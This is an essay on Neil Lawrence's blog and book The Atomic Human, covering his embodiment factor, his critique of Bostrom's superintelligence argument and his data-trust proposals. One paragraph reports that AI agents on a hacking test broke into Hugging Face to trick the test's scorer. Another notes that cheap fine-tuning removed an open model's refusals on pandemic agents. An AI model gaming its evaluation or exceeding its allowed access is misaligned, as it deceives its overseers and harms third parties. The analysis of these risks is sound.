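# Inverse Probability: Neil Lawrence's blog on AI, information and society

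## The blog, its author and The Atomic Human

Inverse Probability is the website and blog of Neil Lawrence, DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. The name is an old term for reasoning backwards from data to its causes. Since 2009 Lawrence has used the site to write about machine learning, in which computers pick up patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and about how the field's success is affecting society. He expects AI to change a great deal, but he thinks much of the public argument about it concerns the wrong thing, a view he sets out most fully in his book *The Atomic Human* (2024).

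This public argument uses three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book Superintelligence made the word common, uses it to mean an intellect far above people in virtually every domain of interest. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The fear that connects the three terms is that somebody will build a superintelligence, be unable to control it, and so cause either outcome.

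### Career and blog

Lawrence came to machine learning from engineering. While measuring the properties of rock on oil rigs, he wondered how a machine might capture what the geologists beside him could infer from his measurements. The University of Cambridge lists his technical expertise as uncertainty and machine learning methods, and a large share of his papers concern Gaussian processes. These methods consider many possible curves that could fit the data, so each prediction comes with a measure of its uncertainty.

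He was a professor at Sheffield, then spent three years as a director of machine learning at Amazon, working on its supply chain. In 2019 Cambridge appointed him to the new chair, funded by DeepMind, Google's AI company. He also leads ai@cam, the university's flagship mission on AI, and lists a company, Trent AI, on his recent talk pages. So he criticises an industry he has fairly close ties to. The funding does not seem to have made him agree with DeepMind, whose stated aim was to "solve intelligence". Lawrence writes in the book that he is uncomfortable with the idea that intelligence is something one solves.

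The blog holds a little over a hundred posts. The first, from February 2009, is about a bug in the MATLAB programming language, and for some years most of the others were about software, conferences and research. Seventy posts date from 2015 and 2016, including most of the essays on AI and society. The posts from those years include essays on System Zero (Lawrence's name for data-driven systems that influence people without their noticing) and on data trusts, and a review of Bostrom's book. He posted less often after that, adding only four posts between October 2020 and March 2026.

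Lawrence had moved his thinking into the notes for his talks on the same site, some of which are as long as a chapter. The site's running list, *Neil Lawrence's Talks* (2026), has at least a dozen entries for February and March 2026, for audiences that included central bankers, MBA students and designers. He reuses whole passages from one set of notes to the next, so a claim from before language models can appear a few paragraphs away from one written about them.

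### Bauby and the narrow channel

In 1995 a stroke destroyed the brainstem of Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor-in-chief of the French magazine *Elle*. He could move his left eyelid and almost nothing else, but his mind was intact. For four hours a day over ten months, he winked to pick out letters on an alphabet grid, writing a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, at about two minutes a word. Lawrence uses Bauby to claim that everybody is in the same condition, only less severely, and the rest of *The Atomic Human* builds on this claim.

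To compare the cases, he uses the bit, a unit from Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs engineer who founded information theory. One bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin toss. Shannon estimated that the average English word carries about twelve bits, so Bauby communicated at six bits a minute. In *R255*, notes for a course on narratives in AI, Lawrence assumes a speaker says 160 words a minute, or about 2,000 bits. The book gives 60 billion bits a minute for two computers. He also expresses the rates as monthly salaries: six dollars for Bauby, two thousand for the reader, and for the computer enough to earn the fortune of the world's richest person every few months.

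To compare thinking as well, Lawrence estimates how powerful a computer would have to be to fully simulate a brain, since nobody knows how to count thoughts. His best guess in the book is the Met Office supercomputer in Exeter, which ranked eleventh in the world when it was new in 2016. On this estimate, a brain has enormous computing power but can communicate only very slowly. Lawrence likens it to a Formula One engine on bicycle wheels, and an ordinary computer to a go-kart, which has a small engine and tyres to match.

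He had worked the idea out earlier, in *Living Together* (2017), where he defined the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

A high factor means that most of what goes on inside an entity stays inside it. Lawrence suggests that, at the low end, an entity that could share all its thoughts would hardly be distinct from whoever it shared them with, and we might as well think of it as a sensor.

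A creature that can compute a lot but communicate very little should spend much of its computing on choosing what to say. To choose well, it needs a model of the listener, and other people are the most complicated things most of us ever have to predict. So each of us carries a rough working model of everyone we deal with, and speech mostly serves to correct those models.

The playwright Beau Willimon gave Lawrence the example of a man who knows that his partner's mother is seriously ill. He comes home, finds his partner silent on the sofa and goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she knows that he knows. Almost no information, measured in bits, has passed between them. The six-word story credited, probably wrongly, to Hemingway, an advertisement for unworn baby shoes, also relies on the reader to supply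 nearly all of it.

Lawrence also wondered why his research group would spend part of a half-hour meeting on the weather and the weekend, and decided that this small talk keeps everyone's sketches of one another up to date. Culture supplies stories that both sides already know, and roles such as parent or boss make behaviour easier to predict. How much people reveal depends on trust. The narrow channel also protects them, because a person can keep a motive private and stay free to act on it. A machine that holds years of someone's data weakens that protection, which is why Lawrence is interested in data governance.

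Organisations have the same trouble on a larger scale. In June 1944 Dwight Eisenhower had a million troops waiting in Hampshire. When Lawrence worked at Amazon, Jeff Bezos headed a hierarchy too big for him to follow. Neither man could hear from everyone or instruct everyone, and the people below them filtered what they heard. Lawrence calls the resulting structure an information topography. It constrains where information can go and how fast, much as hills and rivers constrain where water and armies can go. In those terms every human being is an island. The metaphor is useful for noticing that someone can have formal power without actual control.

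### How good are the numbers?

Lawrence's inputs to the embodiment factor vary considerably. In *What Kind of AI have we Created?* (2016), the slides for a talk in Sheffield, he assumed that the brain performs a petaflop (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second) and that speech carries 100 bits a second, which gives a person a factor of about 10¹³. A desktop computer performed 10 gigaflops (10¹⁰ operations a second) and sent a gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, for a factor of 10. A year later he raised his estimate for the brain to an exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second), which increased the human factor a thousandfold to 10¹⁶. Even the 100 bits is a high estimate, since 150 words a minute at twelve bits each comes to 30 bits a second.

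In later talks he converts the ratio into the time it would take to communicate one second's worth of computing. He gives 20 minutes for a computer, 5 billion years for a person and 15 trillion years for Bauby. The last two figures are inconsistent, because they imply that Bauby was 3,000 times slower than a speaker. He was about 330 times slower, so his figure should be nearer 1.7 trillion years. *The AI Moment*, a set of Lawrence's course notes, also understates the speed of a 16-petaflop machine working on 64-bit numbers, giving a thousand trillion bits a second instead of about a million trillion.

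The figure for machine bandwidth has also grown, from 60 billion bits a minute in the book to 600 billion in *Preserving the Human in the Age of AI*, a talk from July 2025. Lawrence (2026) showed the higher figure again to the Bedford Skeptics a year later. These discrepancies matter little, because the 2016 factors are a trillion-fold apart and a thousandfold error would still leave a billion-fold gap.

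A better reason for caution is that the two figures measure different things. The human figure is the computation needed to simulate a brain, while the computer's figure is the arithmetic it actually does. A desktop computer's figure would also be much higher if it measured the computation needed to simulate the machine transistor by transistor. Lawrence acknowledges that he is using a proxy, and in 2017 he put a question mark beside the exaflop, but the proxy overstates the brain's computation by an unknown amount.

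Computers have also become faster since 2016. A single chip that runs large AI models can now do about a petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second), at the low numerical precision sufficient for such models. That matches Lawrence's 2016 estimate for the brain. His recent slides give a computer's connection as 600 billion bits a minute, or 10¹⁰ a second, which would give the chip an embodiment factor of 10⁵. This is a rough calculation, not one of Lawrence's. Chips in a data centre have much faster links to their neighbours, which would lower the factor. With either connection, the chip's factor is far below a person's 10¹³. To reach that figure on the slower connection, the chip would need to do 10²³ operations a second, a hundred million times what it does now.

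But the factor depends on the channel as well as on the computer or person using it. If the same chip answers a person in text at 100 bits a second, its factor is 10¹³, the same as the 2016 figure for a human being. Computers can communicate with each other at much higher rates, but the channel between a computer and a person is about as narrow as the one between two people.

### Human-analogue machines and the atomic human

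Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work across that narrow channel, and Lawrence calls them human-analogue machines. *What is the Future for Probability in the Era of Generative AI?*, the notes for a 2023 talk, defines such a machine as one that has built a "feature space" analogous to the one a human brain uses to reason. A feature space is a system's internal map of its subject, with things placed close together if they resemble each other in some relevant way. The idea is that because the model had to reproduce human writing, its map came to resemble ours, and so it can cope with the vagueness of ordinary speech.

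"Analogue" here has its older engineering sense. The MONIAC, for example, was an analogue computer that modelled some of the British economy's behaviour, and nobody mistook it for the economy. Lawrence also compares language models to the control stick in the Apollo lunar lander. A computer sat between Neil Armstrong and the engines, but the stick let him draw on his years as a test pilot in aircraft whose columns moved the control surfaces directly. A language model could similarly let people use plain conversation to work with a high-bandwidth computer. Lawrence also sees the danger, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned of, that people will use such machines to counterfeit human beings.

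The "atomic" human is whatever remains after machines have taken over everything they can. The word comes from Democritus, who imagined cutting matter into smaller and smaller pieces until he reached one that he could not cut; *atom* is Greek for uncuttable. Lawrence asks whether people also have a last piece, one that machines cannot take away. He thinks they do, and he looks for it among our weaknesses. In an interview with *New Scientist* he listed things that a computer cannot experience: that we die, that those close to us die, that others can betray us, and that we can lose our reputations. He said that human intelligence depends on these limits and that machines will never have them built in.

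The book also makes a shorter argument against superintelligence and the technological singularity, a runaway process in which a technology improves itself beyond human ability. Lawrence calls the singularity "hooey". He compares intelligence to the children's card game Top Trumps, where a Ferrari beats a Ford Transit van on speed but loses on carrying capacity. No card is best at everything, so he argues that it makes no sense to rank intelligences on one scale. He is surely right about that, but the Ferrari and the van are both faster than a pedestrian and can both carry more. Bostrom defines superintelligence only by comparison with people, so a machine could meet his definition even if no intelligence is best at everything.

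### Reception

Most reviewers liked the book. Stuart Jeffries in *The Spectator* ranked it among the best so far on the dangers and benefits of AI, and Andrew Robinson in *Nature* found it demanding but fascinating. The most common complaint was about its structure. Brian Clegg of *Popular Science* gave it four stars out of five but disliked the way it told its story, and mentioned James Joyce. Lawrence replied that he had mixed the stories on purpose so that readers could do some of the thinking themselves.

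An anonymous reviewer for Publishers Weekly called *The Atomic Human* a "muddled inquiry", full of tangents on steam engines and squid. The reviewer also objected that Lawrence calls himself an optimist about AI while attacking companies for releasing software that they cannot control, though those two positions seem compatible. Lawrence describes at length how Eisenhower decided when to invade Normandy, and asserts that AI lacks that kind of judgement, but in the reviewer's opinion he barely develops the comparison. This criticism is more serious, because judgement is one of the things that the narrow channel is supposed to have given us.

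Norman Lewis, in *Spiked*, objected to the premise. He wanted readers to resist the idea that humans are fragile, limited, "atomic" and no match for their own technology.

### Different, or irreplaceable?

Even if the numbers are roughly right, and judgement, culture and trust did develop around a narrow channel, it does not follow that a machine cannot have them. People learned to read one another because they had to, but a computer might reach the same predictions in another way. Lawrence described one in 2017: with enough storage and data, a machine can do without any inner model of human motives, because people are very predictable. His talk notes say that computers are impressive at simulating the weather and poor at predicting our moods. That may have been true when he wrote it, but the embodiment factor does not imply that it will stay true.

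The six-word story about baby shoes is a good test of Lawrence's argument about bandwidth. In the 2023 notes he repeats an old passage saying that a computer cannot understand the story's depth because it cannot model the human complexity underneath. Later in the same notes, he says the new machines have an understanding of human cultural context. A language model today will readily explain what probably happened to the baby and how the parents feel. It learned this from text, which people had already managed to produce despite their limited bandwidth. Lawrence may mean "understand" to include grief. In that case the model presumably fails, but because it has no child to lose, not because of bandwidth.

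Bandwidth would be an odd basis for distinguishing humans from machines, since engineers can restrict a machine's bandwidth. A petaflop machine limited to 100 bits a second would have the same embodiment factor as a human, but the limit wouldn't make it any more human.

Vulnerability is a better basis for the claim, as the hot drink shows. Lawrence asks what we would think if a digital assistant had made it instead of the partner. Even if the assistant got everything right, including when to put the kettle on, the drink would not show the woman that someone who loved her knew what had happened. Its value to her depended on who made it. The same is probably true of other things, such as a promise from somebody with a reputation to lose or an order from a general who will have to answer for the dead, and "irreplaceable" seems a fair word for them.

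However, this claim is about what people want from one another and implies no limit on what machines can do. Someone who fears superintelligence could accept it in full and still cite Lawrence's own table, in which machines pass information to each other 300 million times faster than people can talk.

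## The case against existential-risk narratives

In May 2016 Lawrence challenged people who fear superintelligence in a long blog review of Nick Bostrom's book. He welcomed philosophers to the debate about AI and agreed that machines would probably far surpass us, but he disputed most of what Bostrom inferred from this.

Bostrom's argument runs roughly as follows. Sooner or later somebody will build a machine about as intelligent as a person. Such a machine could help to design better machines, so within years, or possibly hours, machines would be far more intelligent than us. A machine like that would act according to its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom thinks it would be very hard to specify a goal we could live with. Almost any goal would give the machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. A machine whose goal was to make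 paperclips, for example, could therefore destroy us without malice.

Readers of the review pointed Lawrence to an earlier one by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who had made several of the same complaints. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) noted that Bostrom gives neither a date nor a probability for the catastrophe, though he took the book's tone to imply a probability of at least a half.

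### What is intelligence?

One of Lawrence's criticisms is that Bostrom is vague about what intelligence is. Lawrence defines it as the use of information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. By energy he means free energy, the part that can do useful work. A driver who checks the traffic report and avoids a jam has used information to save fuel.

Lawrence uses an example from machining to explain why a definition of intelligence matters. Engineers long ago built tools that could make more precise tools than any human hand could, and those tools made better ones still. This runaway self-improvement frightened nobody. Precision is defined as how far a part may stray from its specification, so engineers can tell how far the process has gone and what will stop it. Lawrence thinks that without a similar definition of intelligence, Bostrom can pick abilities from different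 places and combine them into the worst case.

Davis objects that Bostrom writes equations for the growth of intelligence as if it were a single quantity. Without that simplification, he thinks, there is much less reason to expect a rapid jump from human level to far beyond it. He also points out that speed only saves time. A slow machine can do whatever a machine ten times as fast can do, if you are willing to wait ten times as long. (This is true, but not much comfort if the fast machine is your opponent.)

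These are good objections to a sudden jump, but they are weaker against the rest of the argument. Kaj Sotala reports in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that Bostrom did point to a definition in a footnote. It comes from the AI researcher Shane Legg, for whom an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different settings. Bostrom needs only the claim that machines could become much better than people at achieving goals, and that claim is clear enough to be true or false.

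### Can one machine be better at everything?

Lawrence also doubts that any machine could beat people in every ability. His later book makes this point loosely with a comparison to Top Trumps, while the review makes it more precisely with the Pareto front, an idea from economics and engineering. Suppose you are choosing a laptop and care only about weight and battery life. You can ignore any model that is heavier than another and also runs down sooner. The rest form the Pareto front, and among those you can get a longer battery life only by accepting more weight. If human intelligence lies on a front like this, a machine can overtake us in one ability only by falling behind in another.

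Lawrence suggests that if our emotional intelligence developed because we communicate so slowly, a machine might have to communicate just as slowly to acquire it, and would then lose one of its main advantages.

But a Pareto front shows only what is possible with the materials available, and next year's laptops may well be both lighter and longer-lasting. A data centre is free of two constraints on the human brain, which had to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal. Even if no single design could combine two abilities, a company could run two designs side by side and send each job to the better one.

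Bostrom's definition also allows exceptions, so a machine that was worse than us at consoling the bereaved could still qualify. A machine could also be dangerous without meeting the definition, if it were far better than people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

### The limits of prediction

Lawrence's best argument is about the limits of prediction. To decide well, an intelligent system has to predict what its actions will lead to. The world is too complicated to simulate exactly, so the system has to use a simplified model, whose errors grow the further ahead it predicts. Lawrence says that more computing power stops helping past a certain point.

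To see why, take a forecast that starts with an error of 0.1%, and suppose that the error doubles every day. After *n* days,

error = 0.1% × 2ⁿ

If a forecast starts with an error of 0.1% that doubles every day, the error passes 100% on day ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the forecast is worthless. If the starting error is a thousand times smaller, at 0.0001%, it reaches 0.1% on day ten and passes 100% by day twenty. Each thousandfold improvement in accuracy adds only ten days. To see a year ahead, the forecaster would need a starting error of about one part in 10¹¹⁰, which is unattainable.

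Lawrence concludes that intelligence will level off, as precision did in machining. He concedes that he tends to agree with Bostrom that this will happen far above present human ability. He only doubts that the results will be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggests. Machines already predict the weather far better than we do, and he doesn't find that unimaginable.

Limits that far above human ability do not protect us. Sotala, who names Lawrence's review as a source of the argument, accepts that the limits are real but replies that their existence does not show that humans are near them. Nor does it imply that machines would need long to surpass us. In the example above, suppose that people can forecast ten days ahead and a machine can forecast twenty. Neither can forecast day 21, but the machine has a great advantage in any contest that depends on days 11 to 20, such as a military campaign or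 trading in a market.

Many problems are also unlike the weather. The steps of a mathematical proof do not change, and a flaw in a program stays there until somebody fixes it. An agent that keeps watching can correct its errors as it goes, which is how people drive across a city without forecasting the traffic lights. It can also sometimes make the future easier to predict, as when locking a door removes the need to predict who will try to walk in.

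Human society is a harder case. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 list of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Chess masters, physicists and weather forecasters do well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists do badly. Most of those who do badly have to predict how people will behave. People may be inherently unpredictable, in which case a machine would struggle too. Or these professions may get too little useful feedback, which is closer to Shanteau's explanation, and a machine with better records could do much better.

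Lawrence himself gives some support to the second possibility later in the same review, where he says that machines with enough personal data may already be able to predict our behaviour better than we can, without any higher intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that uncertainty about society will hold a superintelligence back.

Lawrence also applies his argument about prediction to Bostrom. In 1865 Jules Verne predicted that people would travel to the Moon and that Americans would get there first, but he thought a giant gun would launch them. Lawrence doubts that anyone can prepare usefully for a form of AI that is thirty years away. His criticism is fair to Bostrom's book, which devotes large sections to copying whole brains and neglects machine learning from huge quantities of data, the route Lawrence considered most obvious and the one the field then took. But Verne was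 right about the destination, and a lawyer who took him seriously in 1865 could have drafted rules on who owns the Moon that would have worked equally well for travel by rocket.

### The savant idiot

Lawrence coined "savant idiot" as the reverse of "idiot savant", someone with one great gift and little general intelligence. A savant idiot is a supposedly brilliant machine that does one particular thing very stupidly, and he finds it throughout Bostrom's book. The machine outdoes us in every way, yet we have to teach it values, and it will follow one crude goal until it has ruined the world. Lawrence says that even the simplest human being balances several conflicting goals. A machine that cannot do this is worse than us at something important, so it isn't a superintelligence.

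Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Greater intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals without determining what those goals are. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without evaluating whether chess is worth playing. Similarly, the paperclip machine might understand human values very well, and even use that understanding to manipulate us, without having any reason to act on those values.

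Lawrence's own definition of intelligence makes this difficult for him to deny. He clarified that it applied to "a given task" after two readers, Rob Bensinger and Michael Tetelman, told him that his first version was sloppy. The clarified definition measures how efficiently something pursues a task, such as making paperclips, wherever the task came from.

The dispute gets more technical over a machine told to make only a million paperclips. Bostrom thinks even this could end badly. He imagines a Bayesian agent, which holds its beliefs as probabilities and updates them as evidence comes in. Such an agent can never be certain that it has made a million, because it might have miscounted. So it carries on making paperclips or, in Davis's summary, keeps checking its count until it has exhausted the universe.

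Lawrence traces the idea to Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice never to start by giving a possibility a probability of zero. Lindley meant it for beliefs held before the evidence arrives, so Lawrence says Bostrom has misapplied it. He also objects that an intelligent agent often responds to uncertainty by doing nothing. The Greek sceptic Aenesidemus recommended suspending judgement, and the mathematics of controlling uncertain systems leads to a similar conclusion, that it is better to wait for more information when acting has serious drawbacks and the outcome is unclear.

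Lawrence seems to be wrong about Cromwell's rule. A Bayesian agent updates a probability by multiplying it by a factor that reflects the evidence, then rescaling. A probability that starts above zero therefore stays above zero unless the evidence completely rules out the possibility, and no ordinary count of paperclips is reliable enough to do that.

His point about doing nothing depends on what the machine cares about. Let *p* be the probability that it is short of a million, *V* the value it places on success, and *c* the cost to it of a further check that would put any shortfall right. The machine should keep checking as long as

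*p* × *V* > *c*

If *c* is above zero and each check makes a shortfall less likely, *p* eventually becomes so small that the machine stops, as Lawrence expects. If the machine's only goal is to have its million paperclips, and it has no other use for its resources, *c* is zero and it never stops. The two men are describing different machines, since Lawrence assumes that an intelligent system will limit its energy use, while Bostrom worries that a programmer will forget to make it do so.

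Davis thinks the programmer's job is fairly easy. He says nobody should write a program that treats all the world's resources as available for its use, and any machine that might try to preserve itself should have an off switch it cannot block. To give the machine morals, he would choose some admirable dead people, whom it could not manipulate, and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He argues that a machine clever enough to manipulate us would have to understand our morality anyway, and he sees no great technical difficulty in then getting it to behave accordingly. However, a machine could understand morality without acting on it, as confidence tricksters do.

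In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the attack with the evaluator METR, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents most often did this to learn how to trick the program that scored the test. Their behavior is close to the combination that Lawrence found contradictory, in which a lot of skill serves a very crude goal. It shows that people can build a savant idiot, whether or not they call it superintelligent. It does not refute his point about the definition, because these agents did not outperform people at everything, and it does not show that a far more capable machine would have goals as crude as theirs.

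### Boogeyman Diplomacy

Lawrence returned to the subject in *Boogeyman Diplomacy* (October 2023), posted just before the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In it he describes a pile of rubbish behind his garage in Sheffield that contained glass, nails and boards covered in lead paint. When his young son headed towards it, the boy's Italian grandfather called out that there was a boogeyman there. Lawrence also wanted the boy to stay away, but he would have preferred him to know about the glass and the nails.

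He thought the summit, with its focus on the long-term risks of the most capable AI models, was making the same mistake as the grandfather. In his view, the AI that people fear merges two real problems: a few companies control access to information, and machines make decisions about people's lives. He compares the result to an asbestos-breathing rat. If you had rats and asbestos behind the garage, you would deal with the rats and then with the asbestos. Governments were already doing something like this, using competition authorities to address control of information and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to address decisions made by machines.

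The comparison has a weakness, because concentrated power and automated decisions affect each other, while rats and asbestos mostly don't. Rulers and company bosses have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, stall or leak information. The more of them a machine replaces, the weaker that check on their bosses' power becomes. The two existing remedies also leave gaps. Competition law restrains companies that abuse their market power, and the GDPR protects people whose data a company uses, but neither would do much to stop an agent that hacks into another company to improve its test score.

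Lawrence did think that talk of existential risk might make it easier for the United States and China to work together. At a meeting in Paris in 2017, he had watched an American official rule out working with China on AI for as long as its government was authoritarian. In 1972, after Richard Nixon's visit, China gave the United States two giant pandas, and Lawrence reasoned that agreeing about imagined risks might likewise be easier for the two countries than agreeing about their real differences. If the summit got them talking, it might be worth the credibility that he thought the British prime minister had lost over it.

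The two governments were certainly talking by the autumn of 2026. Axios reported in September that they had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence, and the US also announced a channel for AI incidents.

Lawrence was roughly right about the subject, since these two governments can discuss superintelligence more easily than surveillance or monopoly. But AI agents had broken into a company by then, so it would be a stretch to attribute the talks to an imaginary danger.

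### Danger without a rogue machine

Both of Lawrence's pieces are mainly about a machine that gets out of control. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that this is the wrong thing to debate. He thinks the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies in the power it would confer, whether people or runaway machines used it. He says many people find a machine takeover implausible and then wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether.

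Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, and to help release it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult of this kind, had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them scientifically trained. One historian writes that police found enough of its sarin nerve gas to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that AI will supply the competence such groups have lacked. Companies train their models to refuse requests like this, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose work Nielsen cites, found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training could make a freely available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

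Lawrence's objections are weak against this scenario. The AI has to be very good at biology and laboratory work, but it can be hopeless at everything else. It does not have to forecast society's behaviour a year ahead. The scenario doesn't involve a savant idiot either, because a human chose the goal.

Nielsen's case also has gaps, which he acknowledges. Nobody yet knows of a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity, and he says the arguments still rest on toy models, as arguments about climate change did in the early twentieth century. The best objection he knows is that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, as they did with damage to the ozone layer. He replies that superintelligence may arrive too quickly for this to work.

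Nielsen and Lawrence would still agree on much. Nielsen wants more effort to go into institutions outside the AI companies, and he suspects those companies of promoting the idea that safety mainly means controlling their own products. The two may differ over what to do about the concentration of power. Splitting up the largest companies would reduce the power that worries Lawrence, but it might also increase the number of organisations able to build the systems that worry Nielsen.

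### Does talk of extinction distract?

Lawrence's practical complaint, in 2016 and again in 2023, is that images of Armageddon distract people from problems that already exist. This is now a common view. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that people who work in AI have mostly been wrong in their predictions, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. (That would presumably count against Lawrence too, as a former director at Amazon.)

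Lawrence's complaint is right only if concern about extinction takes attention away from present problems. He asserts that it does, or could, but neither post gives an example of a regulator or government that dropped a present problem to work on a distant one. This could happen, since ministers have limited time. But people can worry about two things at once, and some measures, such as outside testing of AI models, might help with both kinds of problem.

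Any downside has to be weighed against the stakes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry much more about climate change than about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Lawrence could fairly reply that nobody knows whether their work would reduce it by that much, or at all. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the odds of extinction are "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. But not knowing the probability is a poor reason to stop investigating it.

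In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and a departing employee accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. At the end of that month Lawrence was the guest on *Should we worry about AI in health care?* (2026), a podcast from the British charity The Health Foundation about how worried people should be after so many doomsday headlines.

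His interviews elsewhere suggest he would rather people worry about AI's effect on institutions. Monocle's *AI is not our enemy* introduces him with the view that AI will change the world, but not in the ways we might fear. In *Interview Neil Lawrence*, from the German government's innovation agency SPRIND, he calls AI a radical change in society's information infrastructure that has already left the workings of every business and public body out of date. If he is right, Nielsen's case is stronger, because those same institutions would have to deal with the new dangers as they appear.

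## Proposals for governing data and software

More than a year before he reviewed Bostrom's book, Lawrence was writing about the power of people who hold data. He has since proposed two main remedies. One is the data trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees manage people's data rights on their behalf and owe them a duty of loyalty. The other is to open software to outside scrutiny and equip professionals, such as lawyers and accountants, to question it.

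### The digital oligarchy

In *Beware the Rise of the Digital Oligarchy* (2015), Lawrence compares companies that hold personal data with the Bank of St George in Genoa, which looked after Christopher Columbus's money, financed the emperor Charles V and governed many of the republic's possessions. The bank drew its power from pooling many people's capital, and a company gains a similar power by pooling records of people's purchases, messages and web searches, because the records reveal far more together than separately.

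Columbus, though, owned his money and could withdraw it. In 2015, Europeans could ask to see the data a company held about them, but Lawrence complained that they could not make the company delete any of it. The GDPR has since given them that right, with large exceptions. He also wanted people to be able to find out which of their data had led an algorithm to its recommendation. At the end of the essay, he disclosed that he was advising CitizenMe, a London startup that promised users control of their data.

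That November, Lawrence switched to a feudal comparison in *The information barons threaten our autonomy and our privacy*. The phone company TalkTalk had just suffered a data breach, which it first feared had affected up to four million customers. Lawrence wrote that TalkTalk had a legal duty to protect its customers' data, just as medieval lords had a duty to protect their serfs. He thought people were slipping back into a kind of serfdom under whoever held their data.

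OpenAI launched a few weeks later, promising to publish its code and research. In *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*, Lawrence called this admirable but less useful than it sounded. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data, so a company with a lot of data keeps its advantage even if everybody has the code.

### System Zero

Lawrence's essay *What Kind of AI* (2015) describes how System Zero, a machine with no higher intelligence, could use such data to steer people. It starts from a theory, made famous by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that divides thinking into a fast, intuitive System One and a slow, deliberate System Two. In the version Lawrence uses, System One is mostly in charge and System Two can only advise it. System Zero sits underneath both, learning what System One responds to and supplying it, while the person attributes the decision to System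 Two. For example, someone buys an expensive watch and believes it was their own idea.

The machine can do this by trial and error. Suppose an app sends half its users a notification that mentions a friend's name, and the other half one that doesn't. If the name brings more people back, the app keeps it and tests something else. Ten rounds that each improve the response by 10% multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. With enough data, the app can keep separate tallies for different kinds of user, such as people awake at three in the morning. None of this requires an understanding of what a friend is or why someone would be awake at that hour.

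As evidence, Lawrence cites a study in which a program using only people's Facebook "likes" judged their personalities more accurately than their friends and relatives did. But predicting someone's personality is easier than changing their behavior, and he gives no figure for how much such a program could influence anyone.

Lawrence expected an unregulated System Zero within five years, and social media feeds that select posts to keep people scrolling fit his description well. His claim that these machines could not understand context or explain themselves has dated, because chatbots can now do a fair amount of both. They can also put arguments to System Two in plain words, so a company that wants to influence someone no longer has to rely on nudges, which if anything makes his worry more serious.

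People could defend themselves by withholding their data, but a doctor can't do much for a patient who reveals nothing. Lawrence wanted people to be able to share data with those they trusted and take it back if the trust broke down.

### How a data trust works

The idea of using trust law came out of conversations Lawrence had with the barrister Jonathan Price in early 2015. Lawrence published it in *Data Trusts* (2016), soon after news that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had shared 1.6 million patients' data with DeepMind, which later funded his chair. He thought patients might well benefit, but he was uneasy that the deal relied on their implied consent.

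In a trust, one person controls an asset but has to use it for somebody else's benefit. Trusts go back to medieval England, where a crusader might sign his land over to a friend before he left, then return to find that he could not recover it under the common law. A separate court, the court of equity, developed to provide a remedy.

In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and Lawrence worked out how this could apply to data. Members place in the trust their GDPR rights to see their data, move it elsewhere in a usable form and, in some circumstances, have it erased. The data itself can stay where it is. The trustees exercise these rights for the beneficiaries, who are usually the members themselves.

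Trustees owe their members undivided loyalty, which is stricter than an ordinary duty of care to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A trustee must also avoid any conflict of interest, much as a doctor should not hold shares in the company whose drugs she prescribes. Delacroix and Lawrence reject the law professor Jack Balkin's idea of making technology companies owe such duties to their users, because a company cannot give users its undivided loyalty while trying to earn as much as possible from their data for its shareholders. They also point out that if a member sues, the trustees must prove they behaved properly.

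They want many trusts, because people disagree about what their data is for. One trust might give it freely to medical research, another might sell it for the best price, and a cautious one might share very little. Members could switch, and a trust that attracted more of them would have more bargaining power. Lawrence cites as a precedent the land societies that followed the 1832 Reform Act. The vote depended on owning freehold land, so the societies bought large estates and divided them among members who could not have bought land alone.

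Having several trusts gives members more choice but leaves each trust with less bargaining power. A social network could more easily refuse ten trusts that each represented a tenth of its users than one that represented them all. The trusts could negotiate together, but then they would have to agree on terms, and members would lose some of the choice that competition was meant to give them.

### An example: patients' records

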